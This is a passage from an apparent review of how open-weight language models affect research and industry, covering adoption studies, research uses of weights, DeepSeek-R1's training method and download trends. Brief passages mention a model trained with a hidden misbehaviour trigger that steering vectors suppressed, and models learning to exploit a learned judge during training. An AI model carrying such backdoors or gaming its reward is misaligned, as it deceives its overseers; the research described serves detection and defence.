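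The researchers' activity fell in the week of the release. Habibi thinks they were trying out the new model instead of working on existing projects, and he left that week out of his main estimates. Activity then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off. In his main difference-in-differences estimate, the researchers' activity rose by 120 percent relative to the comparison group. His estimates range from 40 to 140 percent across different methods and time periods.

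These percentages are easy to misread because the measure gives a lot of weight to people who were rarely active. If one researcher goes from one contribution every ten weeks to one a week, and another goes from 20 a week to 21, their increases are 900 percent and 5 percent. The average increase is about 450 percent, but their combined output has risen by only 9 percent.

Habibi also analysed the raw counts, which give more weight to busy people, and found that each researcher made about 0.8 extra contributions a week. He reports a figure of 1.133 from a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts. This is much more likely to be a ratio, which would mean that activity rose by about 13 percent. If it were an ordinary coefficient, activity would have more than tripled, since $e^{1.133} \approx 3.1$, which is far outside his own range. Every version shows an increase, but the total amount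 of work probably grew by far less than 40 percent.

#### Was LLaMA the cause?

The researchers' activity was already rising relative to the comparison group before LLaMA appeared. When Habibi allowed each group its own straight-line trend, his main estimate rose slightly, to 134 percent. He got similar results when he reweighted the comparison group to match the researchers' earlier path more closely. These checks make it unlikely that a steady earlier trend explains the whole result. They are less convincing against a trend that was speeding up, which could have happened after ChatGPT came out less than three months before LLaMA.

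GPT-4 followed on 14 March, 18 days after LLaMA. To exclude its effect, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data from the 30 days before LLaMA's release and the 17 days after it. Activity still rose significantly, though by less, and he saw no separate jump when GPT-4 came out. This is good evidence that GPT-4 alone did not produce the increase. But 17 days is a very short time to judge the effect on research. The leak also happened in those 17 days, so the estimate combines the effects of Meta's limited release and the unintended, unlimited one that followed.

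The comparison group, programmers on unrelated projects, is a more serious problem. It cannot correct for a general boom in AI, which would raise activity among language-model researchers but not among these programmers. Habibi decided against using other AI researchers for comparison because progress in language models was affecting them too. That is sensible, but it means his estimate of LLaMA's effect includes the effect of anything else that excited language-model researchers that spring. He had no data on who used LLaMA, which would have helped to separate these effects.

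His choice of researchers may have added to the apparent effect. He collected his list of papers in January 2024, and it apparently includes papers that came out after LLaMA. Someone who published a language-model paper in the autumn of 2023 was probably writing more code for it that spring, whether or not LLaMA existed, but many of the comparison group may have finished work on their projects years earlier. A list of researchers drawn up before February 2023 would avoid this problem.

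Habibi says his data do not support strong causal claims. LLaMA very likely encouraged some new work, since projects such as Alpaca could not have existed in the same form without it, but his study is much weaker evidence of how large that effect was.

#### Public and private work

Any extra work helps the whole field only if other people can see it, so Habibi looked separately at commits to public projects. These rose among academics. He found no significant change among company researchers, although their total GitHub activity had increased.

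Companies may have used LLaMA and kept the results private, as PyTorch's licence also allows its users to do, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The estimate for company researchers is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.20, and the estimate for academics is 0.43. The company researchers' public work may not have changed at all, or it may have risen as much as the academics' did. Some of the company researchers' additional activity may also have been reviews and bug reports on public projects, which commits do not include.

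### Developers who changed direction after Llama 2

Wu, Lin and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models and AI Innovation*, examined what developers on Hugging Face worked on, which may be a better indicator of progress than how active they were. They used Llama 2's release as a natural experiment, comparing developers who had been building text-generation models with those who built other kinds. After the release, the text-generation developers shifted some of their effort to other areas.

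Wu and colleagues call the release a commoditization shock. Small developers who had spent months on a general text model now had to compete with a free one from Meta. Building another such model became less worthwhile, and basic competence at building them became less valuable. Experienced developers narrowed their focus to areas where they could still stand out. Less experienced ones tried a wider range of applications, since they now had a good base model to start from.

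The newcomers resemble the biologists who started using DuPont's mice after the company relaxed its terms. If the text-model developers had been duplicating each other's work, the field gained from their move, because three mediocre chatbots contribute less than one good chatbot and two tools for something else.

The same shift could reduce the help that a company gets with its own model, since giving away a strong product may drive off potential contributors as well as potential competitors. Meta's argument for openness relied on outsiders improving Llama, but some of the people best able to do so left text generation when Llama 2 arrived. They may still have reported faults or published useful methods.

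The study also has a weakness common in difference-in-differences work. The text-model developers moved into areas where the comparison group was already working. If their arrival changed what the comparison group did, it no longer shows what would have happened without Llama 2. The move is probably real, but its size is hard to establish. Any rise in activity outside text generation is also partly due to developers moving there from text generation.

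### Why give a model away?

If so much of the benefit goes to others, a profit-seeking firm needs a reason to pay for it. Habibi offers one in a mathematical model of a technology company that owns a language model and a share of the products that could use it. The company can sell access to the language model, or release it and let outsiders help improve it.

In his model, quality grows with the amount of computing that people devote to using and adapting the model. If $q$ is its quality now, its quality in the next period is

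$$q' = q + \psi K_{\text{own}} + \phi K_{\text{others}}$$

when the model is open, and

$$q' = q + \psi K_{\text{own}}$$

when it is closed. $K_{\text{own}}$ and $K_{\text{others}}$ are the computing that the company and everyone else put in, and $\psi$ and $\phi$ measure how much each improves the model. By opening it, the company gains the last term of the first equation and loses the money it could have earned by selling access.

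Whether opening the model is profitable depends on the company's size. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company controls a share $m$ of all possible products and outsiders control the remaining $1-m$. Outsiders' improvements raise the total profits of all products by $100(1-m)$ million dollars, and the company receives a share $m$ of that increase. The company gives up $20(1-m)$ million dollars in sales of access by opening the model.

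| Company's share of products | Gain from outside improvements | Lost sales of access | Net gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 million | $18 million | −$9 million |
| 30% | $21 million | $14 million | $7 million |
| 60% | $24 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $2 million | $7 million |

Companies of intermediate size have the strongest reason to share their AI models. A company with few products has little use for a better model and would rather sell access, while one that owns nearly everything gets little help because few outsiders remain to provide it. Habibi finds the same pattern in his full model.

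He argues that even the largest technology companies are far from owning everything. As a rough measure, he counted the other technologies covered by patent applications for language generation. IBM's applications covered 25 percent of these technologies, Google's 13 percent, Microsoft's 12 percent and Meta's 11 percent.

But if Meta, Google and Microsoft are about the same size by this measure, size cannot explain why Meta released its best models for years while Google kept its largest ones closed. Zuckerberg's explanation to investors, that Meta has no cloud business through which to sell access, is better. It would mean that Meta loses fewer sales by opening a model than the table assumes. If lost sales were a quarter of those shown, a company with 10 percent of the products would gain 4.5 million dollars by opening the model instead of losing 9 million.

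#### The effect of a lead

Habibi's model also predicts that a company will openly release an AI model only if it is not too far ahead of the best open one, because a large lead would let the company charge much more for access. He checked this against 86 AI models with scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge marked out of 100. A model with a 10-point larger lead over the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about as likely as non-profit organisations to release a model openly, while other companies were about 18 percentage points less likely than the non-profits to do so.

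This is a correlation among only the models that had test scores, and it may have other causes. For example, developers may keep their strongest models closed because they consider them more dangerous. Meta's recent decisions loosely fit the prediction. It kept Muse Spark's weights closed when it again had a model that could compete with the leading ones, and released the weights of a later version after some months of exclusive use.

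Habibi's model suggests that companies and the open-source community do not always want the same thing. When outsiders become better at improving open models, a company with a small lead profits, but a company with a large lead loses because those outsiders are improving its competitor. The company with a large lead would even set its prices lower than it otherwise would, to keep customers from switching to the open model and helping it grow. The same company might therefore support open development at one time and try to hold it back at another, as its lead changes.

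#### What owners expect to gain later

Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, tried to estimate how much model owners gain now and expect to gain later. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen group between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six points, including the licence and the disclosure of training data, and counted how many developers built on it each month.

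More open models generally attracted more developers, but the advantage shrank as the models got better. In their estimates, the effect of openness on adoption is proportional to

$$6.45 - 14.92\,q,$$

where $q$ is the model's score on a scale of intelligence from 0 to 1. The median model scored 0.17, which makes the effect clearly positive. It reaches zero at about 0.43, and the best model in the sample scored 0.58. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run on their own machines, so the freedom to do so is worth less.

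They also looked for signs that a model's owner learns from its users. For 62 pairs of successive models, they estimated the next model's quality from the current model's quality, the next model's size and the number of developers who had built on the current one. An additional 100 developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's score, or a fifth of the average score. This is the closest thing to a direct estimate of step 4 for language models, but it is fragile. The typical model in this part of the data had far fewer than 100 such developers, and the result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. A laboratory that is improving may also attract more developers and produce a better successor, even if it learns nothing from them.

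Jamison and Yu then reasoned that a firm will make a model more open until the cost of opening it a little further equals the benefit. They divided the benefit into short-term gains from more adoption now and long-term gains from better models later. They concluded that the short-term gains cover less than half of the costs, so firms must be counting on long-term gains for the rest. Meta's short-term gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Of the four owners they examined separately, only Qwen had a clearly positive short-term gain.

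Jamison and Yu had no direct data, such as company accounts, on what openness costs. They inferred the costs from how open the firms had chosen to be, assuming the firms had chosen well. For this calculation, they set the value of each new adopter at 2.5 on the model's internal scale. When they then estimated that value from the data, they got 0.03, about eighty times smaller. They tried repeating the calculation with the new estimate until the two values agreed, but the procedure was unstable, so they kept 2.5. Their "less than half" figure therefore deserves little weight as a measurement.

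The idea that firms release models for later benefits is still plausible and matches what Zuckerberg told investors. But Jamison and Yu's method can misclassify other motives as expected improvements in future models. If Meta released Llama partly to recruit researchers or push down a competitor's prices, the method's long-term estimate could include some of that value.

In their model, what competitors learn from an open release is also a cost, because it weakens the owner's position. But that learning is one of the main ways a release could speed up progress in the field as a whole. A firm that correctly weighs its own costs and benefits may therefore release less than would be best for everyone else.

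## What scientists do with open-weight models

Scientists' findings from studying an open model may help the field more than anything the owner gets back from releasing it. But an open release adds to those findings only when scientists need the weights themselves and could not do the same research by querying a closed model.

### Research that needs the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked for this dividing line in published papers. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed the most-cited papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 after removing duplicates). They also reviewed about 200 papers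 on closed models, 137 of which used one. They sorted all these uses into eight kinds.

| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task, usually on a small set of examples | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examination | Inspect the weights, or the numbers the model computes as it runs | 27% | To a very limited extent |
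| Compression | Shrink the model so that it needs less memory or computing power | 27% | No |
| Modification | Change the model in some other way, for example so that it can handle longer texts | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Broaden the model's general knowledge by training it on a large body of new text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge several models, or connect a language model to one that processes images | 8% | No |
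| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how well the model runs on a particular chip or phone | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Give the model inputs and study its outputs | Not counted | Yes |

All but eight of the 137 closed-model papers relied on prompting alone. The other eight fine-tuned OpenAI's models through its paid service, and Miller and colleagues found them only by searching specifically for such work. The service accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data and offered a few settings, but researchers could not see what changed inside the model.

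Prompting is still enough for a lot of research, including tests of a model's abilities, biases and safety. Researchers mainly need the weights when they want to change a model or explain its behaviour. A group at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open models on a chemistry dataset, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

Some of this work has helped people who never used the original model. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, one of the main calculations in a language model. At least seven other papers in the sample used FlashAttention. This is a clear case of follow-on innovation, but GPT-2's published design probably mattered more than its trained weights, because FlashAttention works on any model with the same kind of attention calculation.

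#### What the sample can't show

Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, because a closed model would have worked as well. The percentages in the table therefore describe only research that needed weights, and we can't use them to estimate how much of all AI research that is. The sample started from the most-cited papers, so it favours successful work, and it misses papers that used a model without naming it in the title or abstract. It ends in 2024 and excludes unpublished work inside companies. None of the eight model families came with its training data, so the study provides little evidence about what fully open models such as Olmo make possible.

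How much open weights sped up research depends on what researchers would have done without them, so a list of uses can't measure it. GPT-2 accounts for 49 of the 258 papers, but OpenAI was slow to release its weights, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how independent researchers built their own version from OpenAI's technical reports. Without the official release, some of the 49 papers would probably have used that version. Few universities could afford to rebuild a leading model today, although they now have many other open models to choose from.

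### Looking inside a model

Suppose a researcher examines a model to learn what makes it refuse a dangerous request. As the model processes the request, each layer of its network turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A real layer produces thousands of them for each word, but in this simplified example it produces only two.

1. The researcher runs the model on 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, and records the layer's activations. They average (5, 2) for the dangerous requests and (1, 2) for the harmless ones.
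2. The difference between the averages is (4, 0), so the first number is higher when a request is dangerous. It may reflect only the topic, however, and have no influence on the answer.
3. To find out, the researcher enters a new dangerous request, for which the layer produces (5, 3). The researcher subtracts (4, 0), and the later layers continue from (1, 3).
4. If the model now answers a request that it would otherwise have refused, the first number helps to control refusal. Adding (4, 0) during a harmless request should then make the model refuse it.

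Researchers call a list such as (4, 0) a steering vector. Someone with ordinary access to a closed model can see whether it refuses, but can't do any of these steps. In one of the papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed, researchers in Singapore identified a few layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safety, then edited those layers to make the models harder to trick into giving forbidden answers.

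Weights alone aren't always enough to work out how training produced a model's behaviour. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that this work often also requires the training data, or copies of the model saved at different points in training.

### Which models scientists choose

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the largest count of the models scientists use. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Because "Llama" can also refer to an animal and many papers mention models their authors never used, Dunivin trained one classifier to recognise genuine references to a model and another to separate use from mere mention. The second classifier matched labels from another language model about 89 percent of the time, and Dunivin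 had checked that model's labels against 150 hand-coded passages. A third classifier removed statements that only disclosed a chatbot's help with tasks such as editing.

This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin focused on the 40 percent that used a single model family, since a paper that compares many models will usually include open and closed ones whatever its authors prefer. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. Half of those, or 22.0 percent of single-family papers, used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in the first half of 2026.

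Llama's share peaked at 12.0 percent in 2025 and fell to 8.6 percent in 2026. Among papers that used several families, it fell from 58.7 percent in 2024 to 41.3 percent. The timing fits the poor reception of Llama 4, but Dunivin did not test for a cause.

#### The link with Chinese institutions

Dunivin then compared papers by where their first and last authors worked. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin found that papers from Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight family. For example, if a researcher with no link to China had a 30 percent chance of choosing one, a similar researcher at a Chinese institution would have a 49 percent chance. In the 2026 estimates, the whole difference came from Chinese models.

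| Estimated share of papers, 2026 | Chinese open-weight family | Other open-weight family |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Dunivin thinks researchers choose models for a combination of factors, including price, performance, language and what their institution supports, and that Qwen's open weights happen to come with that combination. Dunivin therefore does not interpret the rise of open-weight models as a turn to open science. If researchers at Chinese institutions were choosing openness for its own sake, they should also use Llama or Mistral more than others do, but they use non-Chinese open models slightly less.

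This reading is reasonable, but the test does not prove it, because a researcher who wanted an open model and thought Qwen was the best would also choose it over Llama. Availability may matter too, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. If that is why Chinese researchers turned to open models, the releases may have helped them a lot.

Open-weight use also grew outside China. Papers with no observed link to China contributed 9.2 points of the 23.1-percentage-point increase between 2023 and 2026. These figures are less certain than the overall counts because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Among papers with enough data for this analysis, the open-weight share in 2026 was 35.8 percent, compared with 44.0 percent overall. Papers by authors with Chinese names were more likely to lack country data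 that year, so Dunivin may have underestimated the link with Chinese institutions.

#### Did they need the weights?

Researchers' reasons for choosing a model make little difference to what others gain. A team that picks Qwen because it is cheap can still publish a fine-tuned copy for everyone to use. But Dunivin counted which models scientists used, not how they used them. Someone who sends prompts to Qwen through a hosting company uses it much as others use GPT, so the 44 percent figure probably overstates how many of these papers depended on downloadable weights.

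Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. Since 2023, about 54 percent of these papers have used an open-weight model and 48 percent a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with many using both. The median open-weight model had only 8 billion parameters. Researchers who only wanted the best answers would usually choose a larger model, so many of those using open-weight models were probably running or altering them on their own machines. But small models are also cheaper to prompt, so this evidence is only suggestive.

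Dong and colleagues also found that the use of open-weight models was more common in richer countries. Where the share of papers using them was 10 percentage points higher, GDP per person was 20 to 33 percent higher, depending on the year. The use of closed models was less closely related to wealth, perhaps because anyone can send prompts to them without owning expensive chips. The need for chips limits the comparison with DuPont's mice, which attracted many newcomers once they were easier to get. A laboratory that received a mouse could generally start work, but a researcher who downloads a large model may lack the hardware to run it.

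### Small copies of closed models

If most researchers work with small models, closed developers might be able to help them without giving away their best ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring this by law. A developer would have to publish a small "analog" of each leading model within one to three months of putting it on the market. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters, a similar design and the same training data. The developer would train it to imitate the large model and release it under a permissive licence. For a model the size of Muse Spark Open, the analog would have 4 to 41 billion parameters.

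The proposal depends on whether discoveries about a small model also apply to a large one. The best evidence comes from steering vectors. In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model to misbehave whenever it saw a hidden trigger. They found a steering vector that suppressed the behaviour and translated it for use in a Qwen model three times as large and a Llama model six times as large. The triggers had worked almost every time in the larger models, but worked less than 5 percent of the time once the translated vectors were applied. Another group moved steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

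These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was eightfold, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original. No target model in the steering tests had more than 8 billion parameters, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models. Translating a steering vector also requires access to the insides of both models, so outsiders could discover something in the analog, but only the developer could apply it to the closed original.

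Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about 93,000 dollars, or 0.1 percent of a leading model's training budget. This looks too low for a model trained on the same data as the original. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter analog trained on that much text would need

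$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second would take about 500,000 hours, whereas the estimate allows 5,700 for this step. At the chip prices they use, the bill would be about 6 million dollars. That is still only around 6 percent of the training budget they assume, so the proposal remains affordable for a large developer.

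Researchers already have plenty of small open models, so an analog would be valuable mainly because it is closely related to a particular closed model. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS come from companies that also develop closed models, but neither is documented as a smaller version of a named product, and OpenAI withheld GPT-OSS's training details. Scientists rarely use either one alone. Among papers in Dunivin's 2026 data that use a single model family, 1.9 percent use Gemma and 0.7 percent use GPT-OSS.

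### What access to closed models could replace

Developers could also let researchers do more with the full model while keeping its weights on company servers, an arrangement known as structured access. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* and found that some had dropped projects for lack of access, including work on behaviours seen only in the most capable models. An 8-billion-parameter analog would not help with that work. Bucknall and Trager recommend a special service that gives researchers stable model versions, more flexible fine-tuning and more detailed outputs.

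Stable versions would help even researchers who only write prompts. Dong and colleagues found that 34 percent of papers using closed models from the three main companies relied on at least one version that its owner had since shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments in full. Only 14 percent of references to closed models gave the exact version. Developers could fix much of this without revealing anything about how their models work, although keeping old models running costs money.

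Some experiments require the probability a model gives to a word the researcher has chosen, which closed models generally don't provide. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something else. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher might check that it considers "leaves" a more probable next word than "water". The model's single most likely answer, perhaps "clothes", would not show how it ranks those two words.

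Even the steering experiment could run remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, already lets researchers read and change the activations of open models on shared computers. A closed developer could build a similar service, but at greater risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities alone, and that deeper access increases the risk of theft. They think developers can manage these risks, but even the outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities before release can often only prompt them. Two such groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most models.

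So structured access could, in principle, replace much of the examination and fine-tuning in the table. It works poorly for the other uses that need weights. A researcher can't test how a model runs on a phone if the model never leaves the company's servers, and a compressed model is of little use to a hospital that can't download it. Depending on one company is also risky. While Miller and colleagues were doing their study, OpenAI halved the amount of data that researchers could use for fine-tuning.

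Researchers would also be unable to share the models they modified. Someone who improved a closed model through such a service could publish the method, but a colleague would have to apply for access before building on the result. DuPont's limits on sharing mice created a similar obstacle.

Somebody would also have to decide which researchers get access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that governments set up an independently run programme, which would at least prevent developers from choosing their own critics. But *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that selecting people by expertise may exclude those whose contributions nobody expected. A committee looking for relevant experience might well have turned down many of the newcomers who started using DuPont's mice.

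## DeepSeek, Qwen and the spread of Chinese open-weight models

Scientists now use Qwen more than any other open-weight model family, but DeepSeek-R1 is the Chinese release whose influence is easiest to trace. R1, which the AI company DeepSeek published in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced a well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but had not explained its training in any detail. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its training, so it is possible to see what outsiders did with each.

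### Training on answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The team chose problems whose answers a simple program can check, such as mathematics questions with one numerical answer and programming exercises with tests. The model earned points for a correct answer and for following the required format, but its reasoning was not scored. The team did not use another neural network as the judge for these problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

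A score is hard to use on its own, because a correct answer to an easy question says little about the method that produced it. PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017, handles this by training a second network to predict the score. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's alternative, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), dates from an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group replaces the second network's prediction. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its advantage is

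$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

For R1, the team sampled 16 answers to each question. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 4 of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

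| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

The model therefore learns a lot from a single success on a hard question and nothing from a question it always gets right. GRPO also limits how much one round of training can change the model. Without the second network, a developer keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

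DeepSeek first used this method alone, on a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. The model produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, 512 per step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This version, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the team started with several thousand readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning.

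### From R1 to later models

Other developers adopted the method within weeks. By March 2025, researchers at Meta had used GRPO to train SWE-RL, a model that repairs software. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that they scored each proposed repair by comparing it with the one human programmers had made, and that the model fixed 41 percent of the faults in a standard test.

But DeepSeek kept its training data and many of its settings private, and on 17 March 2025 a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University wrote in *DAPO* (2025) that other researchers were still struggling to match DeepSeek's results. The group published its own code and data, along with four changes to the training method. One of them, dynamic sampling, handles the case in the last row of the table by replacing questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. Starting from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters,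 the group beat DeepSeek's score for a Qwen model of the same size, in half as many training steps.

Nine days later another group published Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias toward long answers. Standard GRPO spreads an answer's penalty evenly over its tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth as much penalty per token as a wrong answer of 1,000, so the model can learn to make its wrong answers longer.

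In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced refinements like these through the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Several of the reports name methods that a different company had published.

| Method and source | Date | A later model that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling (ByteDance and Tsinghua) | March 2025 | GLM-4.5, from Zhipu, 2025 |
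| GSPO (Alibaba's Qwen group) | July 2025 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, from Meituan, 2026 |
| Masked importance sampling (Inclusion AI) | October 2025 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, from Nvidia, 2026 |

Developers usually generate answers with one program and update the weights with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The last method, masked importance sampling, ignores tokens for which the probabilities differ too much. By January 2026, researchers were also using GRPO in narrower subjects. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), on teaching a language model to play Go, calls GRPO "widely used".

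This is follow-on innovation of the kind that supporters of open releases predict, and much of it came back to the Chinese companies that had started it. But the volume of work is a poor guide to its value. Pan counted 1,598 papers between January 2025 and June 2026 that proposed a general method for training language models by reinforcement learning. Only 37 of the methods were added to any of seven open-source programs that developers use for such training. Over five successive quarters, the number of new papers rose from 72 to 386, but the number of methods added to at least one of the programs within 180 days stayed between 5 and 7.

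Good methods could spread very fast. GSPO was in one program three days after publication and in four more within a week. Publishing code did not seem to help adoption, since 44 percent of the papers behind adopted methods had released theirs, the same share as among the other papers. Testing on large models was more common among adopted methods. Of those from 2025, 41 percent had been tested on models with 30 billion parameters or more, compared with 10 percent of the others. Many good ideas may have gone unnoticed, because 96 percent of the methods that no program adopted never came up in the programs' public discussions. Adoption by a program doesn't prove that many people use a method or that it works better than the alternatives.

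### What the weights added to the paper

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys two ways outsiders reproduced R1, only the first of which required the model itself. In the first, called distillation, developers gave R1 a large set of problems, kept the solutions that passed a check, and fine-tuned a smaller model on them. Hugging Face collected solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems this way, and another project assembled 1.4 million examples. DeepSeek had also used distillation to train small models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems. It published the models but not the examples.

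Two of the copies matched DeepSeek's own distilled model on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's model, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6, and two outside projects scored 72.7 and 73.0 with Qwen models of the same size. The contest has 30 questions, so the gap between the three is a fraction of one question. A third project reached 56.7 with only 1,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues also found that only two of the projects reported checking properly for test questions in their training data.

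These projects could have bought R1's answers through DeepSeek's paid service. But with the weights, a group could generate as many answers as its own chips allowed, from a version that would never change. DeepSeek's licence also allowed groups to train other models on those answers. The projects could not have used OpenAI's o1 in the same way, because OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users.

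The second way was to repeat the reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compare 15 models that other developers trained this way. Ten started directly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, so their developers used the method from DeepSeek's paper and Alibaba's weights. Three started from the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The smallest of the ten had 3 billion parameters, which is small enough for a university group to train.

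R1's weights therefore gave many people a quick, cheap way to copy an existing ability, but the copies became less useful as better models appeared. The paper showed how to produce the ability without a teacher model, and developers were still refining that method in 2026. This suggests that the paper did more to speed up progress, while the weights mainly gave small models a one-time improvement.

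The effects of publishing the method and releasing the weights are hard to separate completely. GRPO had been public for eleven months before R1, but the wave of reproductions came only after DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could test. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a paper on similar training in the same week as R1 but kept its model's weights, and its paper inspired far fewer reproductions. R1's weights may have helped by convincing people that the method was worth the effort. But R1 may have sped up the field by only a fairly short time, since Moonshot's paper shows that other companies were arriving at the same idea.

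### Downloads and derivatives

R1's reproductions depended so heavily on Qwen because Alibaba offers its models in many sizes, including very small ones. The wider shift toward Chinese models is visible in Hugging Face's download records. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. Their main comparisons also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

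Before late 2022, American developers accounted for more than 60 percent of downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent and American developers for 15.8 percent. DeepSeek and Qwen together had about 14 percent. Most of the remaining downloads were of models from unaffiliated individuals and online groups with no single home country.

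*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a much wider gap. It tracked about 1,500 leading language models and calculated that Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times between late 2023 and March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count. Longpre and colleagues included models for images, sound and video, and in their national totals they credited downloads of a compressed copy of a Qwen model to the country of whoever made the copy. Lambert and Brand looked only at language models from established developers and counted repeated downloads by the same user. Counting repeated downloads favours small models, which automated tests download many times. In February 2026, six Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters had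 as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models were unusually popular for their size, while recent models from DeepSeek and Zhipu did worse than average.

Derivative models are slightly better evidence of new work. Qwen was the base for 1 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. Lambert and Brand excluded copies that were only format conversions, but they relied on developers to label the base model correctly. Lambert also campaigns for more investment in American open models, and a Chinese lead helps his case. However, Longpre and colleagues found the same direction of change with different methods.

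These shares do not measure how much Qwen added to the total, since some of its users would otherwise have fine-tuned Llama. Qwen's advantage over Llama may have been large by 2025, after Llama 4's poor reception.

### People who compress and adapt models

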